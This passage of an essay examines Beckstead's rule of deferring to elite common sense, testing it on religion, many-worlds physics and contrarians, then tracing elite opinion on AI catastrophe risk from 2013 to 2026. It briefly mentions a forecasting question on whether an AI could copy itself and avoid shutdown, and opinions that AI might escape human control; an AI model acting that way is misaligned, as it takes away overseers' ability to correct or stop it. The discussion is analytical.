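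The groups also differed over what kind of evidence should count. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and thought of the large mammals that died out when humans arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, analyses conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast and likewise traces disagreement about existential risk to different assumptions about what causes what. People who differ in these ways can agree on nearly every fact and still reach different conclusions. If Nora's evidence is a long theoretical argument and her reference group resembles the sceptics, then under Beckstead's rule she should give it as little weight as they would, however strong it seems to her.

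The sceptics said that demonstrations would move them more. Both groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Even so, the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

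Another question that mattered a lot to both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says this is probably because participants would take a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that new information had come out. That is reasonable of each participant, and it is roughly what Beckstead recommends. But if many members of a group wait for each other, Nora could make a good case to each of them separately and find that almost no one changed their mind until a few happened to do so at the same time.

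## What if elite opinion looks plainly wrong?

Sometimes trustworthy people hear a good case against their view, don't change their minds, and still look wrong to the person who made the case. Before Beckstead's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against simply following the majority, citing religion, beliefs about diet, and the rejection of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Beckstead answers in *Common sense as a prior* that a few such examples are weak evidence against a practical rule, and that a careful critic would most likely find some areas where the rule needs limits. That is fair, provided those areas don't include most of the questions for which people need the rule.

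### Does the rule recommend believing in God?

Religious belief is more popular than atheism, and Beckstead accepts that intelligent religious people would be hard to talk out of it. He still thinks his rule doesn't recommend believing in God, and he gives seven reasons, all of which he calls weak.

People who are trustworthy by generally accepted signs seem to him much more likely than the public to be atheists. He cites a 1998 survey in which only 7% of respondents from the US National Academy of Sciences said they believed in God, though he grants that scientists are probably unrepresentative. In his experience, atheism is also more common among people who try very hard to get the question right, and religious people become atheists much more often than atheists become religious. Most believers grew up in religious families and have social reasons to stay religious.

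He also doubts that the agreement is substantial. Believers differ so widely about the higher power that they may not be talking about the same thing, and the most impressive religious people he knows behave and think about the future much as atheists do. Few people have the patience for long arguments about religion, so it is hard to test atheism by trying to persuade them. He therefore thinks someone who has considered the question unusually carefully can give more weight to their own view.

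The point about conversion has to account for the sizes of the two groups. Suppose ninety people in a hundred grow up religious and ten grow up atheist. If a tenth of each group switches, nine people leave religion for every one who joins, even though neither side is better at persuading the other. So conversions count in favour of atheism only if religious people switch at a higher rate. The survey figure also doesn't show how many of the other scientists were atheists and how many were undecided.

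Beckstead admits that his reasons rely heavily on personal experience and feel "uncomfortably close to lousy contrarian excuses". He is right to worry, because someone with a crank theory of diet could also say that doctors picked up their views in training, would lose standing by changing them, and won't sit through a long argument.

He concludes that most religious people should be substantially less confident, and that atheists who haven't tried very hard to be right should be modest. He thinks people who have clearly thought hard about the question can be fairly confident that God doesn't exist. He wanted a principled way to make the rule favor atheism more strongly, which suggests he was partly judging the rule by whether it agreed with what he already believed.

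Yudkowsky thought the reasons were good, but saw them as reasons to break the rule. He also asked who had made scientists the elite on the question of God, when an ordinary person might name theologians or the Catholic Church. Beckstead replied that the best Ivy League graduates would give scientists' opinions reasonable weight without relying on them alone. He wasn't sure they would think theologians had tried hard to be accurate, and he thought they might look to philosophers and converts instead.

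In 2018, Lewis and Habryka, a programmer who helps run LessWrong, debated how to tell who the experts are, and Lewis considered who might count as an expert on whether God exists. Theologians and most people in the world believe in God. People with high IQs are more often atheists than the general population, and philosophers lean towards atheism too. But philosophers of religion, who spend the most time on the arguments, are mostly believers, at least in the United States. Lewis admitted that people can "gerrymander" the experts to get the answer they want.

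Lewis suggests looking at what happens when groups that disagree talk to each other. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have said that no bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have disagreed. An outsider who couldn't follow the physics could still ask whether explosives experts changed their minds after talking to the physicists, or what governments with access to both decided. Beckstead's evidence about converts is of this kind. It is harder to skew by choosing who counts than a list of experts is, but it would be stronger if he had conversion rates.

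### Are most physicists wrong about many worlds?

Yudkowsky wanted to show people that they couldn't rely on elites. He thought bad reasoning by theologians wouldn't stop readers from trusting physicists, so he chose the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics as his example. If physicists could get this wrong, he expected AI researchers to do no better on the dangers of AI.

He thought elite common sense gave about a 40% probability to the view that there is only one world. After applying a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are more likely, he put the probability below 1%. In his view, the equations already describe all the branches, so a single-world theory has to add something that removes all but one, and he sees no good reason to believe in any such thing.

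Moving from 40% to 1% takes a likelihood ratio of about 66. Under Beckstead's rule, that ratio is set by trustworthy people, who would listen to physicists. One commenter pointed out that similar arguments were available when the leading physicists made up their minds, and that only a minority accepted them. So most physicists would probably endorse a much smaller ratio.

Jonah Sinick said that putting the probability of a single world below 1% required some combination of three beliefs: that most great physicists didn't know the argument for many worlds, that they had no equally strong argument for a single world, and that Yudkowsky was plainly far more rational than they were. Sinick thought each was probably false. Yudkowsky relied mostly on the claim that single-world theories don't work, and partly on the claim that great physicists judge evidence poorly outside their calculations. He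 wrote "I don't need a hero license!" and refused to argue that he was superior to them.

Sinick replied that 99% confidence in a way of reasoning means expecting it to succeed in 99 out of 100 similar disputes, though he could accept 80% or 90% confidence. Suppose that Yudkowsky's argument settles the matter if his reasoning is sound, and that he should otherwise return to a 40% credence in a single world. If he is 90% sure of his reasoning, his credence in a single world should be 4%, and if he is 80% sure, it should be 8%. To get below 1%, he has to be more than 97.5% sure. On these assumptions, Sinick's objection defeats Yudkowsky's extreme confidence but leaves many worlds well ahead.

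Commenters who knew more physics had further doubts. The argument for many worlds assumes that the equations are exactly linear, which means roughly that any two solutions can be added to make a third. Existing quantum theory doesn't account for gravity, so it is only an approximation, and the final theory may not be linear. Another commenter with a physics background argued in detail against one version of this objection. A reader who knew only Yudkowsky's essays could hardly have judged who was right.

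Beckstead, who had put the probability of many worlds at between 50% and 85%, thought the case was little evidence about elites in general. No experiment can really tell the interpretations apart, so physicists don't care much which is right, and they might reason better if more depended on it. He also thought the question was largely philosophical. He would hardly depart from physicists' opinions on string theory, but he thought the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, on which a measurement leaves a single outcome, was popular but very bad. Every philosopher of physics he had discussed it with agreed.

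One problem with this reply is that Beckstead thinks trustworthy people defer to philosophers much less than to physicists, so if the question belongs to philosophy, its experts deserve less deference. Another is that turning to philosophers after hearing the physicists is open to the objection Yudkowsky raised about Blu-ray, that Beckstead was choosing the elite to fit the answer.

One commenter proposed raising money to pay a leading physicist who rejected many worlds to read Yudkowsky's essays and answer them in depth. Yudkowsky expected the physicist to produce "awful amateur epistemology", and thought readers on both sides would end up more convinced of what they already believed. He may have been right about the readers, but someone who decides in advance that a critic's disagreement will only show incompetence can't learn from it.

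The researcher Carl Shulman generally thought Yudkowsky too quick to assume that experts had failed, but he made an exception for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Physicists who reject many worlds publish their arguments and don't claim to have further ones that outsiders can't follow. Several rival interpretations also turn out to be many worlds under another name, or a refusal to answer the question, so physicists disagree less than the polls suggest. This is a better defence than Yudkowsky's, because trustworthy people could check it without first deciding who is right about the physics.

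### Shulman's challenge to strong modesty

Shulman also pressed Lewis, whose strong modesty gives one's own conviction no more weight than that of one equally reliable person. He suspected that on awkward questions Lewis would either reach absurd credences or quietly abandon the rule. Lewis answered with five credences and a short reason for each. (Libertarian free will is the view that people choose freely and that earlier causes don't determine their choices.)

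| Claim | Lewis's credence | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.1 | Intelligent and well-informed people tend to be atheists, but some excellent judges are religious |
| People have libertarian free will | 0.1 | A fair minority of philosophers and other able people think so |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.005 | Christianity is a very small part of what theism allows, and historians and similar experts weigh against it |
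| Someone has achieved cold fusion | 1 in 100,000 | Scientists strongly agree that nobody has, and believers seem much less reliable |
| Extrasensory perception has occurred | 1 in a million | Scientists and elites almost all reject it, and its researchers predict badly |

Lewis describes himself as pretty much an atheist, and he would put his figure for God closer to zero if not for the religious people he respects. But the figure depends heavily on whom he leaves out. He mostly discounts the public, because people don't form their religious beliefs independently, and philosophers of religion, because believers are more likely to take up the subject. Suppose the public averages 85%, philosophers of religion 70% and other philosophers 15%. Weighting the three groups equally gives about 57%, while dropping the first two leaves 15%. He has good reasons for discounting those groups, but he had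 to supply the reasons himself.

Lewis's credence in the resurrection is harder to explain as deference. If his credence in God stays at 0.1 because of excellent religious judges, and half of those judges are Christians who believe that Jesus rose from the dead, deferring to them in the same way would give about 0.05. Lewis's figure is a tenth of that. He remarks that Christianity is a very small part of what theism allows, but that is an argument about possible gods, not evidence of what any group of judges believes. He may well be right, but here he seems to do what Shulman predicted.

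His one-in-a-million probability for extrasensory perception depends on how he combines opinions. Suppose one able person in a thousand gives it even odds and the rest give it one chance in a million. The plain average is about one in 2,000, while the geometric mean of their odds is barely more than one in a million. Lewis expects the correct method to give effectively the same results as plain averaging, but here the two averages differ by a factor of about 500.

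Shulman suggested that someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that God exists should act on it, perhaps by researching theology to look for a way to bring about infinite value. Lewis replied that virtually no theists recommend this, so deferring to them about what to do if God exists counts against it. This applies Lewis's rule consistently, though probably few theists have considered the idea.

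Lewis adds that if his credences are absurd, the more likely explanation is that he is an idiot, not that strong modesty is a bad practice. But the same reasoning could defend any rule against any bad result. A better test would be to give the same list to several people who accept the rule and have them work separately. If their answers differed as much as their own impressions did, the rule would be having very little effect.

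### Why are the most successful people so unconventional?

Beckstead agrees that the most successful people often pay the least attention to conventional wisdom. But he suspects that better-informed elites would back many of their choices. He also thinks that the successful follow elite common sense in many areas and bet against it where they are most likely to be right.

Beckstead then warns against looking only at the winners. The gamblers who won the most may have used the riskiest strategies, but so did the ones who lost the most. Suppose a thousand people each put £100 on red at a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, and another thousand each put £100 on a single number. About 486 of the first group end up with £200, about 27 of the second end up with £3,600, and everyone else ends up with nothing. The biggest winners all make the riskier bet, but both groups lose an average of £2.70 per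 person. Beckstead thinks people who give little weight to elite common sense are more likely to do revolutionary good, but also more likely to join cults, become crackpots or waste their time.

Unlike roulette players, however, some mavericks may have a lot of skill. Lewis looked at people admired for being right when the experts are wrong. He thinks their bold guesses are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not, and he compares them to venture capitalists. An investor whose companies fail four times out of five can still double their money if the fifth returns ten times what it cost.

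It can be worth exploring a contrarian's idea without believing it. Suppose a typical challenge to a consensus has a 2% chance of being right, and a challenge from a particularly good contrarian has a 20% chance. Nora should take the good contrarian's challenge ten times as seriously as a typical one, and still think the consensus four times as likely to be right. Lewis thinks contrarians should treat their own ideas the same way. He is reporting an impression and gives no tally, and he credits the philosopher William MacAskill with the point that some contrarians with good records may just have been lucky.

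Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hero Licensing*, defends unusual ambition through an invented conversation set in 2010, when he was starting a Harry Potter story with a rational hero. A stranger describes a possible 2014 in which the story is the most reviewed of more than 500,000 on a fan fiction site and some readers call it the best book they have ever read. The Yudkowsky of 2010 puts the chance of an outcome at least that good at about 10%. Pat Modesto, a character who argues from how similar projects usually turn out, puts it at 0.1% and considers that generous.

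The story did succeed like that, and if both figures had been real forecasts, the result would favour Yudkowsky's by a hundred to one. But he wrote most of the dialogue in 2014, when he already knew the result. His stronger point is that anyone can dismiss a plan by comparing it with a set of projects that mostly failed. His story had less than one chance in 500,000 of becoming the most reviewed when compared with all the stories on the site, but its prospects looked good when compared with the few books whose rational heroes he admired. Choosing the comparison leaves as much room for bias as choosing whom to defer to.

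Deferring to elites can also make people slow to accept a correct view. One commenter on Beckstead's post thought David Hume was right about nearly all the basic questions by about 1740, and that most educated elites didn't agree with him until the 1910s. The commenter leaned towards thinking Hume's confidence was justified, but admitted this mostly reflected a low opinion of elites. Lewis accepts that modesty would have made people slower to recognise the horror of slavery, but replies that modesty also keeps people from being swept along by mistaken moral enthusiasms, which he thinks are more common. Frequency alone doesn't settle the matter, though, because one delay over slavery may do more harm than many passing enthusiasms.

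### Where Beckstead thinks the rule is weakest

Beckstead thinks his rule works badly for bets against conventional wisdom that could bring huge gains, take few resources to try, and give a clear result within a tolerable time. Many business ideas and scientific hypotheses that sound crazy may meet these conditions. He thinks it can make sense to back a few of them without convincing trustworthy people that you are on the right track. Yudkowsky's story is a good example, since he wrote it in his off hours and readers could review it as he went. Beckstead adds that someone with a great unconventional idea should be able to convince a fair number of trustworthy people that it is worth trying, which is easier than convincing them that it is true.

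This exception rarely helps with questions that have no experts, because people seldom get quick feedback on their answers. The stakes can also be high, as when a doctor changes career because of an estimate like Lewis's.

The rule is also weak on subjects that people won't think about carefully and try to get right, such as religion and politics. On religion, Beckstead lets people who show strong signs of careful thought rely more on their own view. Nora could use the same exception elsewhere, but she would need to check that people are refusing to listen, not just disagreeing. She should also look for people who have listened. On religion there are many, both believers and atheists, so she would still have people to defer to.

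## Did elites take AI risk seriously before 2023?

By 2013, when Beckstead published his rule, people around LessWrong had argued for years that engineers might one day build machines far more capable than humans and lose control of them. Few generalists had listened to the case that this could cause a catastrophe, so it was unclear whether there was an elite opinion on AI risk to start from.

Taking AI risk seriously can mean at least four things, from the weakest claim to the strongest:

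1. An AI catastrophe is possible enough to deserve study.
2. Preventing one should be a priority for governments.
3. The probability of one is at least several per cent.
4. People should slow down the development of AI because of it.

Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could still want a few people to study it, much as astronomers look for dangerous asteroids. The case for slowing AI down has to be much stronger, because doing so also delays any benefits. But people differ in how much risk they think justifies action. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project thought a 1% risk was already high, and such a person might want governments to act on a probability well below several per cent.

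### Would leaders cope?

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. He asked on LessWrong, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* By elites he meant decision-makers, who are only part of Beckstead's reference group. He set out an argument for hope, and owed its structure to Carl Shulman. AI will probably give visible signs before it becomes dangerous, leaders will probably take precautions once they see them, and the precautions will probably be enough. If each step is 80% likely, the conclusion is only about 51% likely, and Muehlhauser doubted some of the steps. He thought there was more than a 10% chance of no visible warning, and that elites often fail to act even when they have plenty of warning.

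He followed this up in June with *Elites and AI* (2013), a small collection of opinions on the question. His own answer was "probably not". Wei Dai thought that some AI would probably escape human control sooner or later, and that if mainstream elites scrambled to slow AI down at the last minute, they would probably be too late. The economist James Miller feared that countries would race to be the first to build powerful AI even if they understood the danger. He also thought investors had a perverse incentive, because a bet looks better than it should if its failure would leave nobody alive to regret losing the money. Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme but didn't say why.

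Others were more hopeful. Jonah Sinick pointed out that countries had used only two nuclear weapons in war, although more than 10,000 existed. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected governments to grow concerned as human-level AI came visibly closer. He also thought companies would keep working on control because they would want to fix systems they couldn't control well.

The first commenter remarked that the sampling was "very locally biased". Muehlhauser had already warned that the quotes didn't represent any particular group. Most of the people he quoted worked at MIRI or wrote on LessWrong and nearby blogs, and another commenter suspected that none of them had ever met a politician. A simpler problem is that nearly all of them were predicting how elites would behave, and hardly any were members of the elite giving their own view of the danger. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun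 Microsystems, is the closest to an exception. In a famous essay for *Wired* in 2000, he worried about robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and offered America's decision to abandon biological weapons as an example to consider. His position was near the fourth level, thirteen years before Muehlhauser asked his question.

MIRI then asked Sinick to look at how leaders had handled similar problems. According to MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), he and Muehlhauser listed six features that would make a past case informative, such as an unpredictable threat, little experience with it, and leaders who would suffer personally if things went wrong. Climate change was a poor match on the last feature, because its harms fall mostly on poor countries. The closest match they studied in any detail was the 2008 financial crisis, which many powerful people failed to prevent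 even though it hurt them. Sinick concluded that the crisis was a small but significant reason to doubt that leaders would deal with AI successfully.

He based this mostly on one book, so the evidence is thin. He also looked briefly at the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, where governments may have acted surprisingly fast. He observed that some of the risks in 2008 went unaddressed because no existing agency was responsible for them, and officials may have thought they were somebody else's job. Nobody in government or universities was responsible for AI risk either, so an official who never mentioned it may have had no reason to think about it.

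### What would they have thought if they had listened?

Beckstead guessed that better-informed elites would take LessWrong more seriously, though not enough to justify high confidence in many of its more unusual views. His guess wasn't about AI in particular, but applied to AI, it would count against being sure that catastrophe is coming. It wouldn't count against the first three levels, since a person can think the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and that governments should act on it, without being confident that anything will go wrong.

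Some people had heard of the idea and put it aside. In another LessWrong discussion from about this time, a research fellow at MIRI observed that people like Bill Gates and Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, had considered the problem but thought it too early to act. He expected them to attend to it if they came to think such AI was close, or were building it themselves. Gates had mentioned the idea in a review of a book by Matt Ridley, and LessWrong readers discussed his remark in 2010 in *Superintelligent AI mentioned as a possible risk by Bill Gates*. Gates wrote that some people would put "super-intelligent computers" on a list of future problems. His own list had bioterrorism and pandemics, which he called the only threats he could foresee that might kill more than a billion people.

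Gates seemed to have considered AI risk and rejected it. One reader wondered whether he privately accepted it but feared that people would think him a kook. Nothing in the review supports that. Still, it is hard to infer private views from public statements in this period, because expressing worry about AI could damage someone's reputation for good sense.

Yudkowsky suggested that leading AI researchers were poorly motivated to think about the danger. In the comments on *Common sense as a prior*, he added that someone might expect them to try harder because the world was at stake, but that hearing such people discuss the problem even briefly ought to dispel that idea. He also mocked a defence he thought others would offer, that the researchers had sound reasons to believe AI was far away and would raise their standards "as doom approaches".

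The defence is stronger than Yudkowsky allowed, and it follows from Beckstead's account of incentives. If people reason carefully when accuracy serves their present interests, AI researchers should reason more carefully as the danger comes closer to them. But the same account implies that their opinions about the danger in 2013 deserved little weight, so Beckstead can't easily use it to defend their later judgment while also relying on those earlier opinions. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that nobody had shown the improvement would come. A company close to building a very powerful machine also has a strong financial incentive to believe the machine is safe.

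Karnofsky, whose thinking shaped much of Beckstead's rule, heard Yudkowsky's case directly. He and two researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who now runs the AI company Anthropic), met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to question MIRI's strategy, and the transcript appeared as *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem on its own and that he didn't expect this to change. He thought designers had to build safety into a system from the ground up, partly because a system could succeed in 10,000 simulated trials and still fail in the real world, where conditions are different.

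Steinhardt replied that the more safety research people did, the later in the process they could add safety. Amodei doubted that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody fully understood how some of its parts worked. They argued mainly about methods, and none of the three visitors treated the subject as a waste of time. This fits Beckstead's guess quite well. But the visitors had chosen to spend an afternoon or so on the subject, so we can't infer from them how a hundred heads of state would have seen it.

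### What prominent people said

In May 2014, the physicist Stephen Hawking published an article in the *Independent* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, named after a film then in cinemas, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". They argued that people would prepare if aliens sent a message that they would arrive in a few decades. Yet little serious research on AI's dangers was under way outside four small institutes.

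The article clearly states the first level, but it gives no probability and contains no call to slow down. Three of the four writers, all but Wilczek, sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutes the article named (University of Cambridge, 2014), so their agreement is partly that of people in the same circle.

That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software he used to speak. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quotes Elon Musk, who had called AI "our biggest existential threat". Neither remark includes a probability. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can truthfully say "could", and the biggest of several threats may still be small. For balance, the BBC also quoted Rollo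 Carpenter, who made the chatbot Cleverbot and expected humans to stay in charge for a decently long time. But even he thought a machine more intelligent than us could conceivably destroy us.

Gates had changed his view by January 2015. In a Reddit question session, reported in Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*, he placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to worry about. He didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. Between his two statements, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence* (2014), a book arguing for concern, which Gates and Musk both recommended. Their response is some evidence that able generalists would worry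 more if they read the arguments, though readers the book didn't persuade had less reason to talk about it.

The replies to Gates mostly disputed how much superintelligence mattered, not whether it was a research topic at all. *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, in *Popular Science*, argued that people who build AI systems saw superintelligence as a low-priority research topic, so nobody should be swayed by a famous outsider's unsupported comments. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander objected that such articles kept quoting the same few researchers, and that leaders in the field had helped to raise the alarm. Surveys of AI researchers from these years are a better guide to the field's views than either side's list of names.

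An economist writing for Econlib, an economics website, was troubled that journalists could compile long lists of very smart people on both sides. When that happens in economics, he wrote, it means economists don't know enough to say who is right, and he would be very worried if the same were true of a threat to human existence. This is a good argument for the first level and perhaps the second. It holds regardless of who is right about the danger, as long as the disagreement is real.

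Gates stopped short of the second level. Asked in another Reddit session in March 2016 whether AI needed regulation, he said it was "worth discussing" because a few people controlling a platform of extreme intelligence would create dangers "in terms of power and eventually control", but that he hadn't seen a concrete proposal (Hutt 2016, *Bill Gates on Reddit*). That is at least partly a worry about people, so even those who said they agreed with Hawking may have feared something different.

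### A president's answer

Barack Obama gave the fullest answer by a serving head of government, in an interview with Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, that *Wired* published in October 2016. Crosbie, writing for the website Inverse, quoted him as saying we were a "reasonably long way away" from machines deciding that humans don't matter. ETCentric's *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* reports that he had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet about machines taking over the world", and to worry instead about hostile groups using AI to break into computer systems. He also wanted more public money for AI, partly so that the technology would reflect the values of a diverse community. Futurism's *Obama* quotes him as saying that most people were worrying about their jobs, not about the singularity, the point at which machines begin to improve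 themselves faster than humans can follow.

Obama had clearly heard the argument and gave reasons for refusing to make AI catastrophe a priority at that time, which is compatible with the first level. He rested his answer on timing, as the word "yet" shows, and would presumably have answered differently if he had thought such machines were near.

A committee of his officials took the same position that month in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. They agreed with private-sector experts that AI with general, human-like abilities was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term fears about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy. They thought the government should do nearly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. This is the clearest considered rejection of the second level from these years. But it relies heavily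 on specialists' forecasts of when such AI would arrive, so it adds little independent evidence about timing.

Later statements were mixed. Musk told American state governors in 2017 that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before it did harm. That puts him at the second level and perhaps close to the fourth, although he had helped found OpenAI, which builds advanced AI, in 2015. In 2018, the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger wrote in *The Atlantic* that the government should consider a presidential commission on AI. He wanted political attention, but he was most troubled that people would come to depend on machines whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The British government wrote in its 2021 *National AI Strategy* that it took seriously the long-term risk from AI with the wrong aims, but the document was mostly about helping the AI industry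 grow.

### Counting the silent

These people are a tiny part of any reference group Beckstead would recognise. Most heads of state, business leaders and Ivy League graduates left no record of a view. It would be a mistake to count them as rejecting AI risk, because they had probably not thought about it, whereas Obama and his officials rejected the second level after hearing the case.

Public statements are also an unreliable guide to what the informed minority thinks. Suppose that out of 1,000 prominent people, 900 have never considered the question and the other 100 are evenly split. If 40% of the worried people speak out and only 10% of the unworried do, the public hears 20 warnings and 5 dismissals, and informed opinion seems to favour concern by four to one. Unworried people have little reason to give interviews about something they think won't happen. But in 2013 a worried person risked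 looking foolish, so the bias may have run the other way then.

Even allowing for this, elite opinion had reached the first level by the end of 2022, at least among people who had formed a view. Gates and Hawking accepted it, and critics like the writer in *Popular Science* conceded most of it. The second level had a few prominent supporters, but the American officials who considered it most carefully in 2016 rejected it. It gained broad public backing only in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction.

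There is little sign that elites had reached the third level. None of the generalists quoted here gave a probability, and most superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities far below several per cent. The fourth level had almost no support outside the circles that Muehlhauser sampled. Someone using Beckstead's rule in 2022 could therefore defend working on AI risk by citing what respected people already thought, but to defend a 10% chance of catastrophe, they would have had to argue that those people would change their minds after looking into it properly.

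## What do elites think of AI risk now, and does the change vindicate the rule?

Many prominent people have spoken about AI risk since the end of 2022, so someone who follows Beckstead's rule no longer has to guess whether elites have a view. Finding out what that view is is harder, because people can sign a statement or fill in a survey without thinking the question through.

### Signatures

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for people to sign. The signatories say that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is the second level of endorsement, that governments should prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe. They give no probability and don't ask anyone to slow down.

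Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI among the signatories. These people are specialists, so they tell us little about what generalists think. About ten of the first fifty signatories have careers outside AI, including Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the Harvard lawyer Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Angela Kane, who used to run the UN's disarmament work. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also names Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

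The organisers wanted to make it easier for people to admit they were worried, and to show them how many others were too. So some of the apparent change in 2023 probably came from people saying publicly what they had thought for years.

Others signed without believing what the sentence seems to imply. Bruce Schneier, the cryptographer Yudkowsky would have asked about Blu-ray copy protection, signed it and within days wrote a blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, saying that he didn't think AI could cause human extinction. He explained that he had read the sentence as a comparison. He would put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and he thought that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and that he should learn not to sign group statements.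 We can't tell from one case how many other signatories read the sentence his way. But he is a careful reader with a professional interest in security, so Nora can't infer a signatory's credence from the signature.

Schneier also agreed with three critics of the statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023). In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They asked whether the threat was as pressing as the pandemic, the war in Ukraine or climate change, and they distrusted industry leaders who called for rules that would strengthen their own companies. These objections concern the second level, since a danger can deserve study without being urgent.

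At a summit in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They accepted that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, through misuse or loss of human control, and promised to work together to understand the danger. That puts them at the first level and moving towards the second. But diplomats negotiate such a text until nobody objects to it, so it is better evidence of what every government could tolerate than of what any of them believed.

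Some people had already reached the fourth level, that AI development should slow down. In early 2023, the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, had co-written the 2014 article with Hawking, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI research. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter made headlines but didn't slow the industry. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported a new statement from the same institute. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it.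 AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the number above 50,000, most of whom are presumably members of the public.

The famous signatories come much closer to Beckstead's broad coalition than those of the extinction statement did. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026) lists Mike Mullen, once the most senior officer in the American armed forces, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right. Susan Rice also signed. She was Obama's national security adviser in 2016, when he told his national security team not to worry as much yet about machines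 taking over the world.

Their reasons vary widely. Robinson feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about machines that imitate people, groom children and sell advertisements. Hardin lists dangers from lost jobs to possible extinction. Many people may therefore support the fourth level's policy without having reached the third level, which requires a probability of catastrophe of at least several per cent. They may not even agree about the policy. Stuart Russell, who signed, said the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Anyone who reads it that way is closer to the second level.

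Most of the politicians, officials and officers on the list had also left office. They can speak more freely than a serving minister, but they won't have to explain to voters or generals why another country built advanced AI first.

### What leaders say when someone asks them

Statements attract people who already agree with them, so surveys are a useful check. The survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers leaders and experts from business, universities, government, international organisations and civil society, which is about as close to Beckstead's reference group as any regular survey comes. It used 1,302 of the responses collected in August and September 2025. Respondents chose which of 33 risks was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and rated how severe each would be over two years and over ten, on a scale from 1 to 7.

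"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" came 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The 2026 ranking counts votes for a single top risk, and 4% of the votes, or about fifty people, were enough for 8th place. The two-year ranking averages everybody's ratings, so a small group could be very worried while most respondents expect little trouble from AI soon. The Forum thinks respondents see the harms as distant, or as part of other dangers such as war and disinformation.

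Even 5th place over ten years is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. The category includes any harm from AI to individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies, so people who expect mass unemployment count as much as people who expect machines to take over. The organisers connect the worry to jobs, societies and security. Respondents also rated severity, not probability, so the survey can't show whether anyone has reached the third level.

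The answers may also have been quick, since the organisers kept any response that took at least two minutes and contained at least one real answer. Beckstead gives little weight to what trustworthy people say off the top of their heads, which is mostly what this survey measures.

The World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026) suggests how far opinion has moved. In 2022, harm from technological advances in general ranked 8th among ten-year risks, and now AI alone ranks 5th. The rise is modest compared with the headlines. Misinformation still ranks above AI, and environmental risks take the top three places. The United Nations found much the same when it asked 1,300 people in 155 countries about 28 risks for its 2026 report. Concern about AI and other new technologies had risen sharply, partly because people feared that a few would gain too much power, but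 inaction on climate change still came first.

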